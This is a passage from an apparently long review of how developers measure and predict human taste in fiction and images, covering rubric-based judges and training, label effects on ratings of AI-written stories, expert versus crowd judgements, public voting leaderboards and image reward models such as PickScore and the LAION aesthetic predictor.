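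For fiction, the evidence about experts is very thin. It rests mainly on the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of the best very short stories. There was no articulability gap there, because the criteria reached 0.605 and the direct model only 0.593. But both predicted the final judge's choices little better than guessing, presumably because an editor had already longlisted all the stories and the differences among them were small. The result therefore doesn't show that explicit criteria can capture an editor's taste.

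### Qualities that people can name but a judge cannot score

For each task, two annotators read 50 texts that the direct model had scored highly but the criteria had not, looking for common features. The most frequent were clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. These are familiar features of good writing, but they are hard to specify precisely enough for a language model to detect.

Novelty is also hard to assess because a judge who reads one story at a time can't know that forty other people answered the same premise with the same idea. A model trained on thousands of those stories may have learned that the idea is common, so part of the gap may come from what the judge gets to read. Spangher and colleagues turned the annotators' observations into new criteria and tried other ways of naming what the direct model had learned, but no attempt closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

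### What the gap costs when someone has to choose

An editor can't work out from a difference in AUC how many bad choices to expect, so Spangher and colleagues looked at groups of competing texts, such as all the stories written for one premise, in which people had favoured some and not others. They took the text each predictor ranked highest and counted a hit if people had favoured it. Selection regret is the direct model's hit rate minus the criteria's hit rate.

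| Task | Hit rate, criteria | Hit rate, direct model | Regret in percentage points (95% interval) | Direct model right : criteria right, when only one is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of a paper* | 71.4% | 88.4% | 17.1 (12.5 to 21.6) | 4.4 : 1 |
| Paper accepted* | 66.8% | 77.7% | 10.9 (7.8 to 14.0) | 2.1 : 1 |
| Maths answer accepted | 50.1% | 56.8% | 6.7 (2.9 to 10.3) | 1.4 : 1 |
| Paper chosen for a spotlight or talk* | 52.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 (2.0 to 10.9) | 1.3 : 1 |
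| Upvotes for a story | 66.7% | 72.8% | 6.1 (1.3 to 10.7) | 1.5 : 1 |

The rows with an asterisk add nothing new. Papers don't come in natural groups, so the calculation for them uses pairs, which makes regret the difference in AUC. The informative rows are those for maths answers and stories. Regret was positive in thirteen of the sixteen tasks, but clearly distinguishable from zero in only six of those. It was negative in one, a caption contest in which neither predictor could see the cartoon.

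For stories, picking at random would succeed 54.2% of the time, because many groups contain more than one popular story. The criteria improve on this by 12.5 points and the direct model by 18.6. The criteria therefore achieve about two thirds of the direct model's improvement, which seems quite respectable for a method whose choices can also be explained.

In a second experiment, three generators produced stories for each premise under six different sets of instructions, and Spangher and colleagues added stories written by people. Both predictors ranked the pool, and the researchers checked where each predictor's top-ranked story placed in the other's ranking. They expected the direct model's top story to rank high on the criteria, since the direct model can learn most of what the criteria measure, and the criteria's top story to rank less high with the direct model.

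In the main text, the direct model's top-ranked response is at about the 70th percentile when ranked by the criteria, while the criteria's top-ranked response is at only the 60th percentile when ranked by the direct model. The appendix results, which cover 852 pools of stories, jokes and maths answers, are much closer, at the 71st and 69th percentiles. For maths answers the order is reversed. The researchers also point out that the coarse scale used to score the criteria could produce such a difference. I would put little weight on the difference.

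The two predictors disagreed about the best story for a premise about a necromancer. The criteria-based predictor ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and got full marks for escalation and payoff. The direct model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top choice about tenth of 22. The pattern was similar over 7,236 generated stories, where the criteria gave more credit for escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the direct model gave more for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A generator trained towards those criteria might well learn to write busy scenes with a lot of dialogue.

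But one result from the same pools favours the criteria. In the larger set of story pools, where people had written about a quarter of the candidates, the criteria ranked a human story first in 74% of pools, against 55% for the direct model. Nobody asked readers to judge these pools, but if readers prefer the human stories, the criteria are the better guide to generated fiction, even though they are worse at predicting Reddit votes.

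### Training writers with rubrics

The strongest case for rubrics holds even if they capture only part of taste. A developer can read a rubric, see that it rewards too much dialogue, and change that line, which is impossible with the weights of a reward model. *POLARIS* (2026), on training small models to write long stories, adds that a conventional reward model reduces quality to a single number, needs its own training, and can go out of date as the generator starts to write differently from the texts the reward model learned from. *POLARIS* instead has a language model score each story on a rubric worth up to 108 points. Three of the rubric's criteria are penalties based on comparisons of generated and human stories, including one for predictable plots and clichés.

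Other projects differ mainly in where the rubric comes from. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses a separate rubric for each request and divides the points earned by the maximum, so a text with 18 points out of 24 gets a reward of 0.75. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model uses an expert evaluator's scores for short stories to write a rubric that helps a weaker model reproduce them. The weaker model only needs to identify which stories in a group the expert rated above the rest, not match the exact scores. *Rewarding Creativity* combines the approaches with a reward model that explains its judgement in words.

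*Aligning Autoresearch* addresses the problem that a language model may rate machine prose above expert writing, in which case training on its scores will produce more of the same prose. It proposes taking passages by expert writers, having the generator continue from the same openings, and searching for a rubric that scores the experts' versions as far above the generator's as possible. The developers then train the generator on that rubric, and repeat the process until they can't find a rubric that separates the two. This uses experts' work without asking them to explain it. However, a good reader might still see a difference after the rubric writer can no longer find one.

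Spangher and colleagues tried the rubric-finding step of this method on jokes, without training a generator. Eight criteria reached an AUC of 0.678, close to the 0.689 from their own 74 criteria. Further revision improved the rubric's performance on the 48 jokes used to write it but not on other jokes, so they kept the first version.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses 13 criteria to train a model to write fiction, adding one every 100 training steps. The criteria start with whether the story fits the request and end with voice and originality, so that the model learns the basics first. The trained model's stories beat the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons on a benchmark called FictionBench, against 57.5% for another rubric method. But three random orders did as well or better, at 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so any benefit probably comes from adding the criteria gradually.

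These win rates shouldn't be taken as the opinion of blind readers. Few published tests seem to have asked blind readers to judge fiction from models trained with rubrics. The blind votes for the retrained FLUX.2-dev leave the question open, because that model makes images and its reward combined a checklist with a learned score. A fair test for fiction would train the same generator once with a rubric and once with a reward model learned from readers' votes, then ask new readers to choose between the stories. Spangher and colleagues did not train a generator and leave that step to future work.

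## What a human judgement records, and whose judgement it is

A reader who prefers one of two stories is reacting to more than the text. Her choice also depends on the question someone put to her, the moment at which she answered, her own taste and experience, and what she believed about who wrote each story. In symbols,

$$v = f(w, q, m, j, b)$$

where $v$ is the verdict, $w$ the work or pair of works, $q$ the question, $m$ the moment, $j$ the judge and $b$ the judge's beliefs about where the work came from. Developers usually keep the works and the verdicts and lose some of the rest. A reward model trained on such a record learns an average over whatever questions, moments, judges and beliefs happened to be in it. That average can mislead developers if the eventual audience is different, or meets the works in other circumstances.

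Asking people a different question can change the judgement they give. Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, describes an experiment in which people said they preferred human stories but were willing to spend as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-generated as on one labelled as human. A developer's conclusion about whether the label matters would therefore depend on whether they recorded people's opinions or their willingness to spend.

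### Two objects that look alike

Philosophers disagree about whether a judgement of art should depend on anything besides the work itself. In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited plywood boxes printed to look like the cartons used to ship Brillo soap pads to supermarkets. The philosopher Arthur Danto asked that year, in his essay "The Artworld", why Warhol's boxes were art and the cartons weren't, when people could hardly tell them apart by looking. The reason can't simply be that an artist made Warhol's boxes, since James Harvey, who designed the carton, was an abstract painter. Danto answered that Warhol's boxes had a place in the history and theory of art, which a viewer has to know about and can't see in the object.

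In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), Danto imagined a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*. Another is just a thing with red paint on it, not a work of art. It makes sense to call the Moscow landscape witty, but not the painted thing, though the two look the same.

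A reward model that receives only the pixels has to give every object in that row the same score. If Danto is right, more votes won't help, because the model never receives the information that distinguishes the works. But the critic Clive Bell wrote in *Art* (1914) that we need bring nothing from life with us to appreciate a work of art. A follower of Bell could accept that the canvases have different histories but deny that those histories make any of them better to look at.

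Developers don't have to settle the dispute. They want to please an audience, so a picture's history matters to them if the audience cares about it. Experimenters can measure how much people care by showing them the same work with different labels.

### The same story with a different label

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did this with short fiction in *Bot or not*, a study that newspapers in several countries reported in August 2026. They used three stories by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. According to the Greek magazine LiFO, each of 1,682 adults read one of the six. They told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. This let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

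Readers' ratings depended on both who wrote a story and who they believed had written it. They rated ChatGPT's stories about 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. Weisberg explains in laSexta's *Los lectores prefieren las historias escritas por IA* that the quality ratings came from how far readers agreed with statements about a story, such as that its style was advanced or its characters had depth. She suspects that ChatGPT's stories did well because they state their themes directly and so are easier to follow.

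Ratings from 1,682 people measure the differences among these six stories fairly well, but three stories by people and three by ChatGPT are a tiny sample of what each writes. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories, one from each of 100 students and the rest written by ChatGPT from the same prompts. Their 380 readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but were less absorbed in ChatGPT's. Neither study is enough to conclude that readers in general prefer machine-written fiction.

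The effect of the label is better established, because experimenters can keep the text the same and change only who they say wrote it. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran a long series of such experiments with ChatGPT's writing. Telling readers that AI wrote a text lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that the penalty appeared for poems and prose, and for stories about people, animals and robots. *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship* reports similar results for short academic texts.

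A penalty of this size could cancel the advantage that Sears and Weisberg found. If a machine's story is rated 6% higher than a person's when the labels are equal, and honest labelling then lowers its rating by 6.2%, its rating ends up at $1.06 \times 0.938 \approx 0.99$ times the person's, roughly a tie. The two percentages come from different studies with different scales, so this is only an illustration.

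*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* found that telling people who wrote a personal story removed ChatGPT's lead over human writers. A story ChatGPT wrote in response to the participant's own scored 4.30 for empathy, compared with 3.96 for a story by another person. When participants knew who had written each one, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, too close to tell apart.

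Labelling a text as AI-generated doesn't always change how people rate it. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which the label made no meaningful difference to ratings of a short text about nutrition. But only about 42% of the people who saw the labelled version reported that the text had mentioned a source, so many may have missed the label. Readers may also care less about who wrote their nutrition advice than about who wrote a story about grief.

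Sears and Weisberg gave 905 other adults two unlabelled stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by a machine, and asked which was which. About 40% answered correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other. Experience with AI helped slightly, but experience with literature did not. Even so, online readers claimed that AI had written three of the five winning entries for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the publisher's check was inconclusive, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*.

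How useful blind votes are for training depends largely on whether the penalty for machine authorship is the same for every work. Suppose readers take 0.3 off the score of anything they know a machine wrote. Two stories from the same generator both lose 0.3, so the one readers prefer without a label stays ahead when both are labelled. But blind votes are a poor guide to how either story would fare against a novelist's. If the penalty is larger for some kinds of story, they can also pick the wrong one of the generator's own drafts. The results from Berg's group suggest that the penalty is fairly uniform, but Appel and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was smaller for science fiction.

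### One set of songs, eight different charts

Other people's choices can influence a person's judgement and change which works succeed. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006 with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so if quality alone decided success, all eight should have ended with similar charts.

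Showing visitors the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular, and it made success harder to predict. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads. The researchers measured a song's quality by its success among visitors who saw no counts. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th of 48 by that measure, but it came first in one group that saw counts and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

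Salganik and Watts later showed new visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' popularity ranking. Most of the songs falsely presented as popular became more popular as a result, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

This affects which records are worth training on. Much of the data that Spangher and colleagues used was votes on Reddit stories and reactions to tweets, which come from people who may have seen how others reacted. Part of a story's vote total therefore depends on who happened to read it first. A reward model can't predict that luck from the text, so over enough stories it mostly acts as noise, but it limits how accurate any predictor can be. Blind comparisons avoid this problem, but they measure something different from sales, because people who buy songs and novels usually know what is popular.

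### Trained writers and other readers

Who judges also matters, and in fiction it can reverse the result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. The 28 writers and three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, using the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors, and had each resulting model write a passage.

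Readers compared a passage written by a human with one written by a machine, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they saw the real author's passage as well and chose the better imitation. Revista Bula, a Brazilian magazine, reports the estimated chance that a reader would choose ChatGPT's passage over the human one. Its figures for the fine-tuned model match those of Chakrabarty and colleagues.

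| Question and judges | ChatGPT with instructions only | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: trained writers | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Better written: other readers | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Closer to the author's style: trained writers | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| Closer to the author's style: other readers | 52.5% | 80.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the human passage about four times out of five, while the other readers leaned towards ChatGPT. If a developer had recruited only one group, the choice of group would have determined which prose was judged better. Fine-tuning shifted the trained writers to a slight preference for the machine's prose.

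Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the percentages. For trained writers judging quality after fine-tuning the ratio is 1.87, which is easy to misread as a win rate of 65%. But it divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds:

$$\left(\frac{0.578}{0.422}\right)^2 \approx 1.9$$

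The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to win rates of about 52% to 63%. So the trained writers' preference is probably real but could be very small.

The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than the other readers did. Kappa measures this agreement, and is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For quality before fine-tuning, it was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among the others. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, but careless reading would also lower kappa, so the figure alone doesn't show the cause. Asking the same people about the same pairs a week later would help, because readers with unusual tastes should repeat their choices more often than readers who click at random.

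Judgements of style and quality could also differ for the same passage. For imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro, trained writers and other readers together chose the machine's version 94% of the time for style and 49% of the time for quality, according to Revista Bula. Each question had only 72 comparisons, nine of them by trained writers.

Some features of the test may have helped the AI. One of the writers, who earned $75 for each passage, said afterwards that she had been short of time and had treated the work as a paid task, although the researchers set no time limit. Another pointed out that she had judged excerpts, not a novel. The novelist Mark Lawrence made a similar point about a quiz on his blog in which readers preferred very short stories by AI. In PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, he says that the human authors in his quiz normally write novels, and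 that AI is most likely to pass for a person in short pieces. Everyone in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues also had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, which the jam experiment suggests may have changed some of the choices.

### What experts and crowds make of novelty

Part of the disagreement seems to concern clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through a program that detects machine-written text. Before fine-tuning, the more likely the program rated a passage to be machine-written, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. The other readers showed no such aversion. The density of clichés accounted for an estimated 16% of the trained writers' aversion. After fine-tuning, the program flagged 3% of the machine's passages, down from 97%, and the trained writers' aversion largely disappeared.

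We would expect this if people tire of phrases through repetition. Someone who has marked two hundred student stories has read about hearts pounding in chests many times, while someone who reads four novels a year may just find the phrase clear. We would also expect this difference between judges if, as Hume held, good judgement requires practice and comparison.

Experts don't necessarily reward novelty for its own sake. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to mark whether each phrase in a set of passages made sense, suited its context and was original. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The researchers compared these judgements with how rare each sequence of words was in trillions of words of existing text. Rarer phrases were more likely to count as creative, but the writers still judged phrases in the rarest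 quarter not creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the creative phrases were more common than average. One of them was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which contains no unusual words.

A generator rewarded for rare wording would therefore mostly learn to write phrases that these writers dislike. They valued surprise that made sense in the passage, and a count of word sequences can't detect that.

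Saakyan and colleagues asked only professionals, so their results don't show what a crowd would have said about the same phrases. In an older study by James Kaufman and colleagues (2008), ten experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of the same 205 poems. The non-experts agreed poorly with one another, and their ratings didn't match the experts'. Together with the result on clichés, this is reasonable evidence that the two groups respond differently to originality. It is less clear that crowds prefer the familiar, since they may just be noticing different things.

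### What public voting sites measure

Much of the public evidence about which generator is best comes from sites that collect blind votes and turn them into Bradley–Terry ratings. Arena covers text, images and video, the research firm Artificial Analysis runs similar contests for images and video, and Music Arena does the same for songs. A rating estimates how often a model's output would beat other models' outputs, given the site's visitors, their requests and how much attention they choose to give.

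Most visitors to a voting site have no reason to look at what they are judging for long. Ban and colleagues found that a score trained on image votes largely failed to detect problems such as a missing object, which suggests that voters often overlook or forgive them. A quick vote is a fair test of an advertisement when a first impression may be all it gets. It is a weaker test of a song that people will play fifty times, or of a film, since a clip of a few seconds can't show whether a generator could hold anyone's attention for an hour. Music Arena collects data on how people listen along with their votes, which makes it possible to separate a vote after three seconds from a vote after three minutes.

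Style affects votes separately from content. In 2024, Arena's team added the length and formatting of text answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of A beating B depends on

$$(s_A - s_B) + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)$$

where $x$ measures a feature such as length and $\beta$ is how much voters favour it. Length had by far the largest effect, ahead of lists, headings and bold type. With these features accounted for, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. As with the Reddit stories, such a correction also removes any real quality that comes with length.

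A developer can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its model Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, and it reached second place on Arena's leaderboard with long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version Meta released to the public ranked around 32nd when Arena tested it. These votes were on general chat, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is for fiction or pictures.

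Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of many uncertain ratings exaggerates how good that version is. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 7 points, the highest rating would be about 14 points too high on average, a fifth of the 69 points by which FLUX.2-dev improved.

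The voters also choose themselves. People who visit a site to compare AI models probably use them more than most people do, and they write the requests as well as casting the votes. Having more voters doesn't fix this. More than 86,000 readers took a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, and 54% preferred AI passages to human ones. The margin of error is tiny with so many answers, but the result describes only *Times* readers who chose to take the quiz, so a children's publisher would learn more from asking two hundred parents.

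### Averaging, weighting and personal models

When people disagree, the simplest approach is to pool all their verdicts and train one reward model on them. This uses every vote and gives no one's taste special status, but it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose 100 readers compare three book covers. Of these readers, 55 like the bold cover best, then the plain one, then the fussy one. The other 45 like the plain cover best, then the fussy one, and hate the bold one.

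| Cover | Votes against the other two | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 55 of 100 and 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Plain | 45 of 100 and 100 of 100 | 72.5% |
| Fussy | 45 of 100 and 0 of 100 | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the bold cover to each of the others, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all these votes gives the plain cover the highest score, because that cover wins the most votes in total. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when judges differ in ways the record leaves out, ordinary training on pooled preferences ranks works by their average success against the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This rule favours works that few people put last. That may suit a hotel choosing pictures for its corridors, but a publisher who needs some people to love a book enough to buy it might do better with the bold cover.

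Another approach is to give experts more weight. Trained writers agree with each other more, so each of their verdicts carries more information about the group's shared taste, and they notice faults that other readers may only come to mind after a whole book. Against this, their taste may not be the audience's. Take the first column of the earlier table, where 19.3% of trained writers' choices and 62.1% of other readers' choices for quality went to ChatGPT. If trained writers have a weight of $u$ between 0 and 1, the combined preference for ChatGPT is

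$$0.193\,u + 0.621\,(1-u)$$

This falls below one half when $u$ exceeds 0.28. Each pair in that part of the study had three trained judges and 19 others, so counting every vote equally would give the trained judges a weight of 0.14. ChatGPT would win with that weighting, but the human writers would win if the two groups had equal weight. The right weight depends on whom the passages are for, so it can't be determined from the votes.

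Some projects calculate each judge's weight from the data, giving more weight to judges who usually agree with the majority. This works well when there is a correct answer and some judges are careless. It can go wrong with matters of taste, because a reader who consistently likes difficult poetry will look unreliable and lose influence.

Developers can also model each person separately. Midjourney, an image-generation company, asks users to choose between pictures and then adjusts its images to their taste. The case for this is stronger where people's tastes differ. Johannes Hönekopp (2006) had people rate the attractiveness of faces more than once to separate personal taste from inconsistency, and found that personal and shared taste mattered about equally. Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agree less about artworks and buildings than about faces and landscapes, so personal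 models should help more with pictures and stories than with holiday photographs.

The difficulty is that one person supplies few votes. A sensible model starts from the average and moves towards the individual as evidence accumulates:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,(\text{her own rate}) + \frac{k}{n+k}\,(\text{everyone's rate})$$

Here $n$ is the number of her votes, and $k$ is larger when people's tastes are similar or their choices inconsistent. Suppose readers as a whole choose sparse prose over ornate prose 60% of the time, one reader has chosen sparse prose once in five comparisons, and $k$ is 10. The estimate for her is 47%, still close to indifference. If she keeps choosing sparse prose at the same rate until she has made 40 comparisons, the estimate falls to 28%, and the model can safely offer her ornate prose. But learning this one preference takes 40 comparisons, and she may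 have different preferences in thrillers and in poetry.

Personal models don't remove the need to choose between people's preferences when everyone gets the same work. Most editions of a novel have one cover, so a publisher with accurate models of a thousand individual readers would still have to decide how to combine them. But the models could show that 55 readers in 100 like the bold cover best and 45 can't stand it, which a single pooled score wouldn't reveal.

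## Models trained to predict human taste

Once a developer has chosen whose taste to follow, they need a model that predicts those people's verdicts on new works. To build one, the developer collects comparisons between works, turns each work into numbers, fits a score to the comparisons, and tests the score on comparisons kept out of the training.

### From comparisons to a score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected comparisons through a web app. A user typed a request, saw two images, and chose one or called a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. The resulting training set has 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 people. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators ranked between four and nine images for the same request. A ranking of nine images contains 36 pairs, so 8,878 requests were enough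 to produce 136,892 pairs.

Both teams then started from a model already trained to match images with their captions. Kirstain and colleagues used CLIP, which turns a request and an image into separate lists of numbers of the same length. Their reward model, PickScore, multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the results and scales the total. ImageReward uses a similar model, BLIP, which combines the text and the image before a small network outputs the score.

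To fit the score, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier. For a request $x$, a winning image $y_w$ and a losing image $y_l$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big] $$

where $\sigma$ converts a lead in score into a chance of winning, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all recorded votes. Each vote pushes the two scores apart with a force of one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. A vote that the model thought 5% likely therefore pushes 19 times as hard as one it thought 95% likely. This is how the model learns from its mistakes, but it also gives careless votes a lot of influence. For a tie, PickScore's version of the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

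Training these models costs little compared with collecting the votes. PickScore trained in less than an hour on eight graphics processors. The harder problem is that a large model can memorise a small set of votes. ImageReward reports that this happened quickly, and that freezing part of BLIP so that training couldn't change it gave better results.

The requests in the test pairs must not appear in the training data, or the model could do well by remembering what people liked for each request. Kirstain and colleagues tested on 500 requests, each from a different user. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the image people chose.

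### The best accuracy attainable

No model can reach 100% accuracy if people disagree about the pairs. Suppose a share $p$ of the audience, more than half, prefers image A. The best guess about the next person's choice is A, which is right with probability $p$. By the formula given earlier, two people picked at random agree less often than that, so a model that always predicts the majority's choice can match a person's choice more often than another person would.

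If two judges agree on a fraction $a$ of pairs, the best accuracy attainable lies in the range

$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The ImageReward annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, so the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting an annotator's choice is between 65% and 78%. The limit is 78% if opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, and 65% if everyone agrees on some pairs and opinion splits evenly on the rest. ImageReward itself scored 65.1%, and a later model from *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached 67.4% on the same test. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether these models are close to the limit or about ten points short of it.

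Collecting many votes on each pair helps to settle this. Gambashidze and colleagues also tested their model on 5,139 pairs of images from newer generators, choosing pairs with at least 20 votes each and the clearest majorities. A perfect model should score close to 100% on these pairs, but theirs was right only 76% of the time. The shortfall is the model's own error, part of which may come from training on images from older generators.

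Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore "superhuman" because it predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts. Guessing scored 56.8%, presumably because the scoring gave half a point for some ties. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had wanted when typing the request. With 500 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so PickScore's lead may be due to chance. I conclude only that PickScore predicts users' choices about as well as an outsider does.

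### The LAION aesthetic predictor

An earlier and very influential model, LAION's aesthetic predictor, scores images without considering the request. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to build open datasets, and made the predictor to score the pictures in them. It takes CLIP's list of numbers for an image and predicts the rating, from 1 to 10, that people would give the image. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced where the predictor's training ratings came from.

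| Training set | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The ratings don't all mean the same thing. Contest voters judged each photograph against others on the same theme, and photographs on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The volunteers rated each picture by itself. Schuhmann trained the predictor on average ratings, which hide disagreement. A picture that half the voters rate 9 and half rate 1 gets the same 5 as one that everyone finds ordinary. In the contests, the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional.

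LAION ran the predictor over its collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. It kept about 1.2 billion with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, and released smaller sets with higher cut-offs. The strictest set has about 625,000 images with scores of at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on this filtered data, so these raters' tastes had shaped its training data before anyone voted on its output. Developers have since become more secretive about their data, so it is hard to say how much the predictor has influenced current generators.

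Taylor and colleagues then used it to score art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman collections. This may be partly because many items in those collections are objects such as pots and statues, and the predictor seems to favour flat pictures. That is a harder way to explain the results for WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. In WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of 479 by Dalí.

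In LAION's own data, pictures with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to pass the 6.5 cut-off, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The audit can't prove that the raters' tastes caused these patterns, but we would expect a model that learned mostly from photographers to prefer realistic scenes, as this one does.

### ImageReward, PickScore and HPS

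The three best-known reward models of 2023, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score), take the request into account. Another team trained HPS on people's choices among generated images. On Kirstain and colleagues' test, HPS scored 66.7% and ImageReward 61.1%. The LAION predictor scored 56.8%, the same as guessing. People preferred the images PickScore selected to those the LAION predictor selected 85.1% of the time.

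The LAION predictor can still tell attractive images from unattractive ones, such as a sunset from a blurred receipt. But two images made for the same request are often about equally attractive, and people choose between them partly by how well each fits the request.

Later versions of HPS used more data, and *HPSv3* (2025) reports accuracies of 72.8%, 85.4% and 76.9% on three test sets. The test sets vary in how different the paired images are and how the researchers chose the pairs, so accuracies can be compared only on the same test set.

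Reward models also go out of date. Gambashidze and colleagues trained one to predict ratings of images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. It gave the top score to most images from newer generators and ranked them almost at random. Models trained on choices between pairs of images transferred better to the newer generators.

### Answering questions or writing a critique before scoring

A single score doesn't explain why one picture beat another. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, broke the judgement into yes-or-no questions, 61 for images and 64 for videos, such as whether an object moves smoothly. Annotators answered millions of them, and a model that can read images learned to give the same answers. The final score is

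$$R = \sum_i w_i\,[\text{answer } i \text{ is yes}]$$

where the bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights $w_i$ come from fitting the same Bradley–Terry loss to people's choices between whole pictures. A developer can read off how much each question counts, or change a weight that looks wrong.

VisionReward also tests how far explicit criteria can go. On one set of image pairs, it was right 81.7% of the time and HPSv2, the second version of HPS, 83.3%, so its questions achieved 95% of HPSv2's gain over guessing. Spangher and colleagues found a much smaller share for stories. But some of VisionReward's questions need taste to answer, such as whether the details are refined, and the model learned to answer its questions from millions of human answers.

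VisionReward does best on video. Its makers tested it on 1,000 pairs of clips, most or all of them about six seconds long, and left out ties. It agreed with viewers 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the next best model, HPSv2, which was built for still images. On clips of two seconds or less, the still-image model PickScore was slightly ahead, with 75.4% against 74.4%. Judging frames separately seems good enough for very short clips, while longer ones need a model that follows the motion. The six-second clips came from the same three generators as VisionReward's training clips, so its lead might shrink on clips from other generators.

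In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a critique before giving scores. People's votes usually come without reasons, so the researchers had a larger model invent some. They showed it two images, told it which one people had preferred, and asked it to justify that choice. They then gave it the images and the justification without the vote, and kept the justification if the model could recover the vote from it. About 72% of the justifications passed. They then trained a smaller model to write such critiques and scores without seeing the vote.

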